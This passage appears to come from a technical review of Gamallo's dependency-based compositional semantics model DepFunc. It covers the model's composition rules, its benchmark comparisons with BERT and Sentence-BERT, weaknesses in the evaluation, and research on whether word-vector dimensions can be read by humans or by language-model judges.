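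The missing formula shows how information passes from *company* to *employee*. DepFunc multiplies the preferences of *fire* by the adjusted vector for *company*, then applies the result to *employee*. Gamallo presents this as an advance on Erk and Padó's model, in which a word's preferences stay the same whatever else is in the sentence.

Some more invented numbers illustrate the effect. The two noun dimensions are "subject of *invest*" and "subject of *resign*". *Company* is (4, 1) and *employee* is (2, 5). The vectors for the usual subjects of *fire* sum to (6, 2), and those for its usual objects sum to (3, 6).

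If we start with the subject, *company* becomes (4, 1) ⊙ (6, 2) = (24, 2). The preferences for the object then become (24, 2) ⊙ (3, 6) = (72, 12), and *employee* becomes (2, 5) ⊙ (72, 12) = (144, 60). If we start with the object, *employee* becomes (6, 30), the preferences for the subject become (36, 60), and *company* becomes (144, 60).

| Word | Subject link first | Object link first |
|---|---|---|
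| *company* | (24, 2) | (144, 60) |
| *employee* | (144, 60) | (6, 30) |

The order greatly changes each noun's final vector. *Employee* looks mostly like something that resigns in one column and mostly like something that invests in the other. The order doesn't affect *fire*, because in both cases its final vector is the product of its static vector, the sum for verbs that have *company* as subject, and the sum for verbs that have *employee* as object.

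The table also shows a weakness of the method. The fully contextualized noun is (144, 60) in both columns, whichever noun it is. The two columns would match whatever numbers were chosen, because in each case the vector is the product of those for *company*, *employee*, the usual subjects of *fire* and the usual objects of *fire*. "Federer beat Nadal" and "Nadal beat Federer" therefore also get the same vector for their fully contextualized noun, apart from a small difference because the 2019 version leaves the sentence's own words out of each sum. Only the vectors for *beat* and the partly contextualized noun distinguish the winner from the loser, and Gamallo does not use the partly contextualized noun to represent the sentence.

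The formula also has the odd effect that the vector for *employee* keeps only the contexts it shares with *company*. This may do no harm in Gamallo's example "the cat chased a mouse", since cats and mice do many of the same things. But in "children eat meat", the vector for *meat* would keep only the contexts it shares with *children*, and there can't be many. Gamallo found that the second round of combination improved accuracy little, and suspected that too few contexts remain after repeated multiplication.

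The rule is also short enough to check against the published results. According to the formulas, the verb's vector should score the same in either order. In the 2021 tests, it does in English and Portuguese, but in Spanish its agreement with human ratings is 21 (out of 100) with the subject first and 55 with the object first. The two fully contextualized nouns should also score the same, but in English they score 19 and 44. Gamallo lists the contrast between Spanish and Portuguese as unexplained and suggests that the test sentences or the parsing may be responsible. Neither would explain the contrast if both orders used the same sentences and vectors. More likely, the program does something that the formulas omit, so reading the formulas is not enough to know what DepFunc does. The code is public, so someone could find out.

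The tree does not determine which order to use. Gamallo mentions two possible principles. One is to start on the left, imitating human listeners, who interpret a sentence as the words arrive. The other is to start with the less ambiguous words. In "the coach drives the team", *team* is clearer than *coach*, which could mean a trainer or a bus, so the object link would come first. In "the team hired a coach", the subject link would come first. Gamallo leaves the choice of principle for later work and tests both directions. Following the calculation therefore requires knowing the order as well as the tree and the vectors.

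Gamallo also hopes that order can distinguish "fastest American runner" from "American fastest runner", which have the same dependency tree. The adjectives' vectors could differ between the two phrases, but *runner* would get the same vector in both, for the same reason that *fire* does.

### Where the method breaks

DepFunc ends with one vector for each content word and none for the whole sentence. It can compare two sentences by their verbs, by their fully contextualized nouns, or by a combination of the two.

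Gamallo leaves out determiners such as *the* and *no*, auxiliary verbs such as *will*, and tense, so "the company fired the employee" and "the company will fire no employee" produce the same three vectors. A user can predict this error without running the program, because the first step removes these words.

The method could in principle work on any dependency tree, but the program handles only a few fixed sentence patterns. Gamallo and colleagues say that these vectors become harder to build as a sentence gains more links of different types, and that the parser is an important source of errors.

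The method fails on idioms for a different reason. It assumes that each word contributes one of its ordinary meanings. In Gamallo's sample from the English test set, people rated the similarity of "firm buy politician" and "firm purchase politician" at 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, presumably because buying a politician usually means bribery. DepFunc's score was 6.3. Gamallo expects idioms and other fixed expressions to need another mechanism.

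"Fake gun" raises a related problem. Gamallo (2017), in *The role of syntactic dependencies in compositional distributional semantics*, describes an early version of the method that represented words as sets of contexts instead of numbers, and combined two words by keeping the contexts they shared. Logicians object to combining words this way because a fake gun is not a gun. Gamallo replies that in a model built on contexts it is a kind of gun, since it shares a gun's shape and colour. That fairly describes what the vectors can represent, but the result doesn't establish what is or isn't a gun.

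In the same sample, people rated the similarity of "machine run application" and "machine move application" at 1.6 on average, while BERT gave 6.7 and DepFunc gave 0, which is outside the human scale. Gamallo explains that the program returns 0 when it finds no words for one of the classes.

Someone who saw only the 0 could work back to the cause as follows:

1. A cosine of 0 means either that the two final vectors share no contexts or that one of them consists entirely of zeros. (Strictly, the cosine is undefined in the second case, and a program has to return something.) Printing the two vectors settles which it is.
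2. Suppose that the vector for *move* is all zeros. It is the product of the static vector for *move*, the sum for verbs with *machine* as subject and the sum for verbs with *application* as object. Printing these three shows whether one of them is already zero.
3. Suppose that it is the sum for *application*. Every word in the program's vocabulary has some contexts with counts above zero, so the sum can only be zero if the class is empty.
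4. A search of the parsed corpus then shows why. Either no verb in the vocabulary has *application* as its object, or the parser gave those links another label.

If none of the three factors is zero but their product is, each word has data but no context appears in all three. This may mean that 500 contexts per word are too few. An empty class instead requires more text, a better parser, or a rule that skips the step.

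Each of these steps uses a quantity named in the model and can be explained without a second model. This is probably the best argument for DepFunc's transparency. On a test of accuracy, DepFunc's 0 would count in its favor, because people rated the similarity of the two phrases much nearer to 0 than to BERT's 6.7. Only someone who inspected the steps would discover that the 0 was not based on any evidence about whether the phrases were similar.

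### What Erk and Padó's model exposes

Erk and Padó's 2008 model, which DepFunc extends, would have handled the missing class differently. Its entry for *catch* has one preference vector for its subjects (*he*, *fielder*, *dog*), one for its objects (*cold*, *baseball*, *drift*) and one for verbs such as *say* and *claim* that can introduce a clause containing *catch*. If either word lacks a vector for the relation between them, the combination fails by definition. A failure is easier to interpret than a 0, which seems to mean that the phrases are unrelated.

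The model also records which positions are full. After *catch* has combined with *ball*, its entry no longer includes a preference for objects, so a reader can see what the verb still lacks. However, Erk and Padó tested their model with only one context word at a time, so DepFunc's problem of order did not arise.

The basic version of the method adds up the vectors of the words in a class, giving more weight to frequent words. The version that agreed best with human ratings then raises every number in the sum to a high power, the 20th or the 30th depending on the type of vector, to suppress noise. After the 30th power, a number that was one and a half times as large as another is about 190,000 times as large. A reader can still see which words went into the class, but can no longer tell much from them about the resulting vector.

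Erk and Padó also compared two preference vectors for a given noun, one built from the verbs that take it as subject and the other from the verbs that take it as object. In the basic version, the average cosine between them was 0.88, so confusing subject with object in the parse would often have changed the vectors rather little. Raising the numbers in the vectors to the 30th power reduced the average to 0.52. Erk and Padó suspect that mislabelled subjects and objects in the parsed text were part of the noise.

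DepFunc's sums resemble those of the basic version, but its vectors are different, so the same check is worth running on it too. According to the formulas, the two Federer sentences differ mainly in the vector for *beat*, by an amount that depends on how much "verbs with Federer as subject" differ from "verbs with Federer as object". If these are nearly the same, the tree will show clearly who won, but the vectors will barely reflect it.

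### What Weir and colleagues' model exposes

Weir, Weeds and colleagues (2016), in *Aligning Packed Dependency Trees*, keep much more information from the original sentences. Their entry for a word records both the words linked to it directly and those further away in the tree, along with the path of links to each. For example, given "he folded the clean dry clothes" and a sentence about buying dry white wine, the entry for *dry* records that something dry can be the object of *folded* or *bought*.

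This makes it possible to combine words without a stand-in. To compose "folded dry clothes", the model shifts each entry so that all its paths start from the verb, and then lays the three entries on top of one another. In the paper's miniature corpus of eight sentences, the words in the verb's position are these:

| Entry | *folded* | *bought* | *hung* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dry* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *clothes* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
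| *folded* | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The last two rows show the two ways of merging that Weir and colleagues propose, which in practice use probabilities or other weights instead of plain counts. Taking the smallest value keeps only what every entry supports, while taking the sum keeps anything that at least one entry supports. Both give the same result whatever the order of merging, and the model can merge all the words of a sentence at once, so a reader does not have to know which link came first.

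The result is a tree in which every position holds a weighted list of words that might have stood there. DepFunc offers less, since it outputs a set of separate vectors and makes no further use of the tree. The lists also make the grammar's contribution visible. On its own, *shoot* has *shot*, *leaf* and *shooting* as its closest neighbours. When it is aligned with *green* and the two are merged by taking the smallest value, it moves towards *fruit*, *stalk* and *flower*; with *six-week*, it moves towards *photoshoot*, *tour* and *rehearsal*. When Weir and colleagues merged the same entries without first shifting them into alignment, the neighbours of "green shoot" included *pyrite*, *plosive* and *handlebars*. These examples are hand-picked, but they directly test whether the dependency links affect the result, because everything else stayed the same.

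With paths of up to two links, a noun's vector has around 230,000 dimensions, most of them empty for most words. In one experiment, with a fairly small corpus and a strict rule about which contexts to keep, taking the smallest value in each position left every adjective–noun phrase with an empty vector. Weir and colleagues therefore reported that they could not compute a score. They suggest filling the gaps with contexts from similar words, which would improve accuracy but would also list words that never occurred with the word in question.

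For whole sentences, taking the smallest value would leave only the sentence's own words in most positions, so the lists would be easy to read but would add nothing to the sentence. Taking the sum gives long, suggestive lists, but a reader has to work out which entry each word came from.

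## How the dependency-based model scored against BERT

DepFunc's slight lead over BERT in Gamallo's 2023 comparison depends heavily on the test sentences and the versions of the two models used.

### What the test measures

Edward Grefenstette and Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh published the English test set in 2011. It has 199 pairs of subject-verb-object expressions. The expressions in a pair have the same subject and object but different verbs, which can mean the same thing in some contexts. "Report draw attention" and "report attract attention" mean nearly the same, while "child draw picture" and "child attract picture" do not. Up to 13 people rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7. A model's score for a pair is the cosine between the vectors it produces for the two expressions.

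The test set never swaps subject and object, so it has no pair like the two Federer sentences. The test requires picking the right sense of a verb from the nouns around it, which is what selectional preferences were designed to do. A model could do well on it without representing who did what to whom.

The ratings are also noisy. *Show* and *express* are synonyms in "child show interest", but replacing *show* with *express* in "map show area" produces an odd phrase. According to Gamallo, some raters marked pairs down mainly for oddness and others mainly for a change of meaning. Sources also report different levels of agreement between raters. Wijnholds, Sadrzadeh and Clark (2020), in *Representation Learning for Type-Driven Composition*, give 74 out of 100, while *Multi-Step Regression Learning for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2013) gives 62.

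All these figures are rank correlations, which compare the order of the pairs and ignore the size of the scores. A correlation of 100 means that the model puts the pairs in the same order as people do, 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and −100 means that one is the reverse of the other. Three pairs from the sample in Gamallo's 2023 preprint show how this works:

| Pair | People | DepFunc | BERT |
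|---|---|---|---|
| system provide / supply facility | 6.5 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| boy meet / visit girl | 4.5 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| child draw / attract picture | 1.5 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

Both models get 100 here. It doesn't matter that BERT gave 6.0 to a pair that people gave 1.5, because that pair still comes last. Now add "employ buy property" and "employ purchase property", which people and DepFunc both scored 7.0 and BERT scored 6.3. DepFunc still has the right order. BERT puts the new pair third instead of first, which moves two others up a place. With *d* for the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* for the number of pairs, the formula is

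ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

BERT's differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so ρ is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4, or 40.

The preprint lists ten pairs in total. The correlation calculated from those ten is about 71 for DepFunc and about 31 for BERT. The gap on the full set is much smaller, so the sample makes DepFunc look better than it is.

### The published scores

The preprint gives these results for the four languages, using the best version of each model. The baseline compares static vectors and ignores context.

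| Model | English | Portuguese | Spanish | Galician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepFunc | 53 | 55 | 45 | 47 | 50 |
| BERT | 45 | 43 | 42 | 57 | 47 |
| Static baseline | 29 | 28 | 29 | 28 | 29 |

Both models are well above the baseline, so both make real use of context. BERT wins clearly in Galician, the language of a separate study by Gamallo Otero, García González and de-Dios-Flores (2022), in *Evaluating Contextualized Vectors from both Large Language Models and Compositional Strategies*. (The first author is the same Gamallo.)

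DepFunc's Portuguese and Spanish scores are probably swapped. Gamallo's 2021 article, where they first appeared, gives 45 for Portuguese and 55 for Spanish, and its text matches its table. Swapping them back leaves the average unchanged but makes DepFunc's lead over BERT 2 points in Portuguese and 13 in Spanish.

With about 200 pairs, a correlation near 50 has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so even the 8-point lead in English could be due to which pairs were included. Gamallo reports a statistically significant difference between the models, but he used Student's t-test to compare the distributions of their scores. In the ten printed pairs, BERT's average score is 6.5, against 4.0 for DepFunc and 4.2 for people. A t-test on the scores would detect that difference even if both models ranked the pairs equally well.

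### Picking the best version

The versions of DepFunc differ in the order of the links, which of the final vectors are compared, and whether the stored vectors stand for words or for words in a particular grammatical position. The 2021 article tries 12 such versions in each of three languages and 8 versions of plain BERT. Gamallo chose the best version of each model by its score on the test itself, which favours the model with more versions. Wijnholds and colleagues also report the best of several versions, for their own model and for BERT.

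The same version of BERT, which used the vector for the verb in a full sentence, scored best in all three languages, while DepFunc's best version was different in each. Choosing each model's version by its total score in two languages, then looking at its score in the third, gives a rough check from the published figures of how much this matters.

| Language left out of the choice | DepFunc | BERT |
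|---|---|---|
| English | 35 | 45 |
| Spanish | 39 | 42 |
| Portuguese | 45 | 43 |

On average, BERT now leads 43 to 40. The check is crude because the three test sets are translations of the same pairs, and DepFunc's Portuguese score would have been 38 if one total had differed by two points. But DepFunc's lead clearly depends on knowing in advance which version to use, and Gamallo gives no rule for choosing one.

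A further weakness of the Portuguese and Spanish test sets is that Gamallo was the only rater. Gamallo translated and adapted the English pairs, 193 for each language, and then rated them, starting from the English averages. To make the ratings more consistent, Gamallo scored odd expressions lower than changes of meaning. This rule is sensible, but it is close to what DepFunc measures, which is whether a verb usually occurs with these nouns. There is no clear sign that the rule helped DepFunc, since its lead in English, where other people did the rating, falls between its leads in Spanish and Portuguese. Still, ratings from several people who had not built one of the models would be better evidence.

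### The transformer missing from the table

The 2021 article includes a stronger transformer that is missing from the 2023 table. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) describes a version of BERT with extra training on about a million pairs of sentences, which annotators had labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. This version scored 61 on the English test, which Gamallo in 2021 called by far the highest score reported on that set. With Sentence-BERT in the 2023 table, the transformer would lead 61 to 53 in English.

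Plain BERT is a weak baseline for this kind of task because it was trained to predict hidden words, and nothing in that training makes the cosine between two sentences meaningful. In the tests that *Sentence-BERT* reports, averaging plain BERT's vectors gave a mean score of 54.81, below the 61.32 for averaging static vectors. Sentence-BERT's extra training raised the large model's score to 76.55. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) leaves BERT out of one experiment on phrases such as "red ball" because of its "poor compositionality".

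Wijnholds and colleagues ran the English test independently and also got 61 for BERT with the extra training. Their plain BERT scored only 24, because they compared vectors for whole sentences. Gamallo got 45 from plain BERT by comparing the verbs, and as little as 10 by comparing whole expressions without articles or inflections. BERT's score therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter extracts a vector from it. Wijnholds and colleagues' own model, which follows a categorial grammar, reached 54, so DepFunc, at 53, is not the only grammar-based model to score in this range.

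Gamallo replies that Sentence-BERT learned from a million annotated pairs while DepFunc used none, and that DepFunc needs far fewer parameters and less text. The point about annotation is fair when comparing what each design can do with similar resources, although DepFunc's parser depends on a hand-written grammar, which also takes human work. The point does less to support the argument for transparency, because someone deciding whether to give up an opaque model will compare DepFunc with the best opaque model available, however it was trained.

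In English, DepFunc used modestly less text than BERT. It used about 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia, while Google trained the original BERT on about 3.3 billion words. The large BERT has 335 million parameters, all tuned in training. DepFunc has almost no trained parameters, but it stores counts, and a vocabulary of 100,000 words with 500 contexts per word would still need 50 million of them. These counts are easier to explain than a network's weights because each records how often something occurred.

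### Shorter sentences and learned vectors

DepFunc did better against Sentence-BERT on an older test. Gamallo and colleagues used 120 pairs of subject-verb expressions, such as "thought stray" and "thought roam", rated by 30 people. DepFunc scored 32.22 and the large version of Sentence-BERT scored 32.12. These figures average rank correlation with ordinary correlation, which, unlike rank correlation, takes the size of the scores into account. The two models nearly tied even though Sentence-BERT had the extra training, but both scored well below the agreement among people, which was 66. On the English subject-verb-object pairs, DepFunc scored 46.79 and Sentence-BERT 56.46 by the same measure.

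When DepFunc used word2vec vectors instead of counted contexts, its best score fell from 32.22 to 22.00 on the shorter expressions and from 46.79 to 37.59 on the longer ones. This supports Gamallo's position, because the counted vectors have named dimensions, so the more readable version of DepFunc was also the more accurate one. The experiment doesn't show that readability was the cause, because the two versions differed in other ways too. DepFunc added the word2vec vectors, which came from words within a short distance of each other, but multiplied the counted vectors, which came from parsed sentences.

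Gamallo and colleagues also plotted the errors. Sentence-BERT tended to rate dissimilar sentences as too similar, while DepFunc's errors were more scattered. They take this as a sign that DepFunc's underlying representation is less biased. But part of the transformer's problem may be easy to correct. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025), in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, note that a few dimensions tend to dominate transformer vectors. Putting all dimensions on the same scale before taking cosines brought their results closer to human ratings. Gamallo's papers don't describe this step.

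### Newer transformers

BERT dates from 2018, so its scores are little evidence of how current models perform. Fodor and colleagues made a more recent comparison using a different set of 2,800 sentence pairs, with about 20 ratings for each. Some pairs are ordinary. In the rest, shared words are a poor guide to similarity in meaning, often because words have been swapped, as in "The professor asked the student for help" and "The student asked the professor for help". Gamallo's test leaves out this difficulty, the Federer problem.

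| Model | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | 80 | −29 |
| Sentence-BERT (newer version) | 87 | 15 |
| OpenAI's sentence vectors | 89 | 18 |
| DefSent, a transformer trained on dictionary definitions | 87 | 49 |
| Hybrid of word vectors and grammatical roles | 65 | 65 |

The hybrid is related to DepFunc. A program labels the role of each part of the sentence, such as the one who acts or the thing affected. The model then compares the static vectors role by role and takes a weighted average, in which the verb counts for 3, the main participants for 2 each, and details such as time and place for 0.5. The model is easy to follow and does by far the best on the misleading pairs, but on ordinary pairs it does worse than a method that ignores grammar. The researchers also corrected the program's labeling mistakes by hand, which gave the model some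 help.

Extra training narrows the gap. After training on a random selection of the new pairs, Sentence-BERT scored between 80 and 85 on the rest. When trained only on ordinary pairs, it scored about 40 on the misleading ones, compared with 57 for the hybrid. So the hybrid's advantage is largest on kinds of sentence missing from the transformer's training data.

These results are about sentence vectors and the cosines between them, so they don't show that a transformer can't work out who asked whom for help. Fodor and colleagues had GPT-4, itself a transformer, label the same roles to check their program.

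A larger model does not necessarily give better sentence vectors, either. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared large language models such as LLaMA and Mistral with encoders of under a billion parameters. They changed sentences in controlled ways, for example by swapping in a synonym, and measured how far the vectors moved. SimCSE, one of the small encoders, often did better than the large models at judging whole sentences. The test sets differ too much to compare any of these figures with DepFunc's 53, but the figures suggest that how a dependency-based model scores against a transformer depends on which transformer is used and whether the sentences test grammar.

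### The Portuguese failure

One version of DepFunc worked in Spanish and failed completely in Portuguese. It stores a separate vector for a word in each grammatical position, such as *company* as a subject, and it processes the subject link first. Gamallo reports these correlations:

| Vectors compared | Portuguese | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | −1 | 40 | 18 |
| Object | 2 | 4 | 10 |
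| Verb and object added | −6 | 30 | 19 |

Gamallo had no clear explanation for the difference between the Portuguese and Spanish results. The two languages are too similar in vocabulary and syntax to account for it. Gamallo's most specific suggestion was that some of the test words might be rare in the required positions in one language's Wikipedia. The Portuguese text was smaller, at 700 million words against 1 billion for Spanish.

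Rare words can't be the full explanation, however. When the same version started with the object link, its verb vectors scored 38 in Portuguese and 39 in Spanish, and a word that is too rare should be too rare in either order. The order of the steps must therefore be involved. The cause could be a mistake in the program, or a shortage of data that lowers the scores only when the model starts with the subject.

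Gamallo wrote that reaching any conclusion would require a thorough error analysis, which the 2023 preprint does not report. Such an analysis looks feasible. It could start by tracing empty vectors across all 193 Portuguese pairs, in both orders, in the same way as for a single score of 0. If few vectors are empty, the next step would be to check which words' contexts remain after the multiplication in each language.

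The 2021 article also reports a puzzling result for the transformers. Sentence-BERT scored higher on bare word triples than on full sentences, 61 to 55, while plain BERT scored higher on full sentences. Gamallo then tested Sentence-BERT with three other networks inside it. One also scored higher on the triples, by a single point, and the other two scored higher on sentences, so the explanation remained unclear. With DepFunc, Gamallo could have examined the failing calculation directly instead of comparing the scores of more variants. That is a practical advantage, but examining the calculation takes time, and the article leaves both puzzles unsolved.

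## Whether the numbers in a word vector can be read

Tracing DepFunc's Portuguese failure back through its steps leads to vectors, so the trace is useful only to the extent that people can read them. In the 2021 article, Gamallo expected the vectors' transparency to make the model's outputs easier to explain, but left the explaining to future work. Other researchers have tested whether people can read the dimensions of other kinds of word vectors.

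### Dimensions with names

In *Comparing Explicit and Predictive Distributional Semantic Models Endowed with Syntactic Contexts* (Gamallo, 2017), each dimension of a word vector is a grammatical context, such as "subject of *run*". Gamallo collected 435,000 of these contexts for 203,000 words from a parsed copy of the English Wikipedia, after dropping everything that occurred fewer than 100 times.

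Gamallo then shortened the lists with log-likelihood, a statistic that is high when a word and a context occur together far more often than chance would predict. For each word, Gamallo kept only the highest-scoring contexts, up to 659, the square root of the total number. *Using the Outlier Detection Task to Evaluate Distributional Semantic Models* (Gamallo, 2018) gives part of the list for *cow*. The top context is "modifier of *dung*", as in "cow dung", with a score of 12.008. The 300th is "object of *sacrifice*", with 0.049. Both entries are easy to understand, and anyone with the corpus can look up the sentences they came from. But the ranking reflects what people write on Wikipedia, and few people would mention dung first if asked what a cow is.

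Gamallo (2018), in *CitiusNLP at SemEval-2018 Task 10*, came close to testing how well the named contexts match what people know about words. The task was to decide if an attribute distinguishes one word from another, as *wheels* distinguishes *car* from *table*. Gamallo's program answered yes if the attribute appeared in the top 500 contexts of the first word and not in those of the second. It was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 75% for the best system in the competition. So the contexts include some of a word's familiar attributes and miss many others.

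Named dimensions seem to reduce accuracy on single words only slightly. In the outlier task, a program must find the word that does not belong with eight others, such as *bottle* among the colours. It succeeded 75% of the time with counted vectors and 76% with learned vectors built from the same kind of grammatical contexts. DepFunc's lower scores with word2vec vectors may therefore come more from the switch from grammatical contexts to neighbouring words than from the switch from counting to learning.

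### Why learned vectors have no natural axes

With learned vectors, the problem goes deeper than dimensions without names, because training usually gives meanings no reason to line up with the axes.

Suppose the two dimensions of a counted vector are "subject of *eat*" and "subject of *bark*", with *dog* at (10, 5) and *cat* at (10, 0). One rotation of the space replaces every (*x*, *y*) with (0.6*x* + 0.8*y*, −0.8*x* + 0.6*y*), so *dog* becomes (10, −5) and *cat* becomes (6, −8). Their lengths have not changed and their cosine is still 0.89, so a program that compares words by cosine will give the same answers as before. But each number now mixes eating with barking, and it is hard to say what the −8 means about cats.

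When word vectors are built from counts, what each coordinate measures is set in advance, but training often determines only the vectors' positions relative to one another, so it could have produced a rotated set with different coordinates. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves this for a model that passes learned vectors to a prediction layer. Rotating the vectors and adjusting the layer's weights to match changes no prediction, so the paper advises against interpreting individual coordinates.

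Rotation also matters for composition. Rotating two vectors and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then rotating the sum, but this is not true of multiplying them position by position. The product of *dog* and *cat* is (100, 0), which rotates to (60, −80), but the product of the rotated vectors is (60, 40). DepFunc's multiplication therefore makes sense only if the axes mean something, which may be why addition worked better for word2vec vectors. In the 2023 preprint, Gamallo describes the starting vectors as pre-trained embeddings, which usually means learned ones, so the argument from named dimensions applies only to the counted vectors of the 2021 experiments.

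Researchers can also look for better axes after training. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), on a model that relates images to text, discusses two methods. Varimax rotates the axes to give each item a few large numbers and many small ones. Independent component analysis (ICA) aims for axes where the values along them vary independently of one another.

In 2012, Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell instead built the preference for readable axes into the learning, in a method called non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE). It starts from a table *X* of corpus statistics, with a row for each word, and looks for two tables *A* and *D* whose product is close to *X*. The rows of *A* are the new word vectors. The method minimises

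½ Σ ‖*Xᵢ* − *AᵢD*‖² + λ Σ ‖*Aᵢ*‖₁, with no negative numbers in *A*

The first term penalises lost information. The second penalises the total size of the numbers in each word's vector, which pushes most of them to zero. A limit on the rows of *D* stops the method from reducing this penalty by shrinking *A* and enlarging *D* to compensate. These rules mean the vectors can no longer be rotated freely. For example, the rotated vector for *cat* contains a negative number, and its absolute values add up to 14, compared with 10 before.

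### The word-intrusion test

To find out whether people can read a dimension, researchers often use a test that Jonathan Chang and colleagues devised in 2009 for topic models, which sort documents by subject. Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues (2015), in *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space*, applied it to word vectors as follows:

1. Take the five words with the highest values in one dimension, say *red*, *green*, *pink*, *purple* and *blue*.
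2. Add an intruder, such as *desk*, that has a low value in this dimension but is in the top 10% of some other dimension. The second condition stops people from spotting it just because it is an obscure word.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask people which one does not belong.

Someone guessing at random will be right one time in six (16.7%). If people do much better than chance, the top words of the dimension share something that people can see.

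Fyshe and colleagues asked 100 such questions about each kind of vector and paid five online workers to answer each one. They compared NNSE with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to compress a large table of counts, and with their extension of NNSE, called CNNSE. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Vectors | Questions with a majority answer | Majority chose the intruder | Share |
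|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 74 | 13 | 17.6% |
| NNSE | 94 | 81 | 86.2% |
| CNNSE | 90 | 80 | 88.9% |

The SVD vectors came from counts of grammatical contexts, much like Gamallo's, but compressing the counts made the dimensions unreadable. NNSE took those same SVD vectors as input and produced dimensions that people could mostly read. The SVD vectors therefore already contained the information, but it was not lined up with their individual dimensions.

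On the SVD questions, at least three of the five workers picked the same word in 74 questions out of 100, compared with about 21 if all five had guessed at random. The word they agreed on was usually not the intruder, so people evidently saw patterns in these lists that had nothing to do with the dimension. This is a good reason not to rely on asking people whether a dimension seems to make sense.

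A dimension can have an exact name and still fail the intrusion test, which measures whether its top words belong together. The top words for "object of *run*" might include *company*, *race*, *errand* and *program*, and it would be hard to say which was out of place. Gamallo's dimensions are easy to trace back to the text, but how well their top words fit together probably varies from one context to the next.

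Whether dimensions can be read also depends on how many there are. *SCDTour* (2025) used vectors from two periods to study changes in meaning. With 200 dimensions, the strongest dimension for *graft* had top words such as *flowering*, *pear* and *deciduous* in the earlier period and *respiratory*, *intestinal* and *pulmonary* in the later one. With five dimensions, none of the methods reliably gave coherent lists of top words, probably because each dimension had to hold several unrelated meanings.

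Even a coherent list of top words is uncertain evidence of what a direction means. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) names one direction "technical-vs-sacred" based on its top 20 words, but acknowledges that the name is an interpretation of the list, not an independent measurement. It also notes that two directions only a modest angle apart can have entirely different top words, so a small change in an axis could change its label.

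*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) avoids the problem of axes with no known meaning by placing words along 28 directions chosen in advance to represent familiar contrasts in meaning. These directions rotate with the word vectors, so rotation doesn't change a word's position along them. But the directions overlap, much as people's ratings of words do, so a word's position on one partly reflects its positions on the others.

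### Language models as judges

Having people find intruders is slow, and researchers increasingly use language models instead. Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, gave five-word intruder tests on word2vec dimensions and ICA dimensions to three people and to GPT-3.5. The people agreed on the correct intruder more often for the ICA dimensions, and GPT-3.5's results were consistent with theirs. An ICA dimension was usually interpretable in only one direction. For example, the words with large positive values might share a clear theme while those with large negative values did not.

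*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared a language model's judgments with people's on features extracted from a small transformer. The test used short passages instead of single words. Four passages activated the feature and one, the intruder, did not, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Human judges found the intruder 65% of the time on average across 56 features. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features in a similar order to the human judges, with a correlation of 0.85.

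However, the model mostly rated features as less readable than people found them. Weaker models judge less accurately. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was right only 27% of the time, so a low score from it is weak evidence that a person couldn't read the feature. Paulo and Belrose did the human judging themselves, and in a smaller check Claude's correlation was 86 with one human judge and 69 with another. A model that agrees with two interpretability researchers may not agree with the people who would use an explanation.

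The usual test also uses only the strongest examples. In Paulo and Belrose's version, people scored 78% on the passages that activated a feature most strongly, well above their overall average. In another experiment, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so more or less strongly than the rest. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time when it was weak and the other four were strong, but did no better than chance when the other four were weak. A judge may therefore recognise what a feature responds to without being able to tell a high value from a low one. If the same holds for word vectors, a reader could know what a dimension stands for but not how a 6 differs from a 4.

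Some researchers do not use a judge. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) scores a dimension by how far the intruder's vector lies from those of the top words. This is fast, but it evaluates the vectors using only the vectors themselves, and words can be close together in the space for reasons that no reader would recognise.

### What composition does to a readable vector

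The intrusion test checks one dimension at a time, before any words are combined. In DepFunc, the choice between combining words by multiplying or by adding greatly changes what a reader then has to interpret.

Suppose *catch* has 500 contexts and 50 verbs take *ball* as their object, each with 500 contexts of its own. The summed vector for those verbs can have up to 25,000 contexts. Multiplying *catch* by the sum leaves at most 500, because any context that *catch* lacks becomes zero. Adding the two vectors can give up to 25,500 contexts.

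Multiplication also makes the list more top-heavy. If one context is twice as strong as another in both factors, it is four times as strong in the product. Cosine similarity has a similar effect, since it adds up one product for each context the two vectors share. A program could therefore explain a similarity score by listing the contexts that contributed most. If another word had the same scores as *cow*, *dung* would contribute about 60,000 times as much as *sacrifice*, so a short list might account for nearly all of the score. Where the contributions are more even, a short list would leave out much of the explanation. Even the best version of these vectors is therefore decomposable in Lipton's sense but not simulatable.

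Fyshe and colleagues studied composition and readability together. They decided in advance to represent a phrase by the average of its two words' vectors, and adjusted the vectors to fit this rule. CNNSE adds a penalty to the NNSE formula for each adjective–noun phrase in the training data. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the phrase's vector and the average of its words' vectors.

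The test was to compose vectors for phrases left out of training and check whether the correct phrase ranked first among about 4,600 candidates. It did for 26% of phrases with CNNSE, compared with 20% when adding SVD vectors and 16% when adding NNSE vectors. The three methods ranked in the same order on agreement with people's ratings of how similar two phrases were, scoring 59, 54 and 45. The readable NNSE vectors therefore combined worse than the unreadable SVD vectors, but CNNSE, which takes composition into account during training, produced vectors that combined better than both and were no harder to read than NNSE's.

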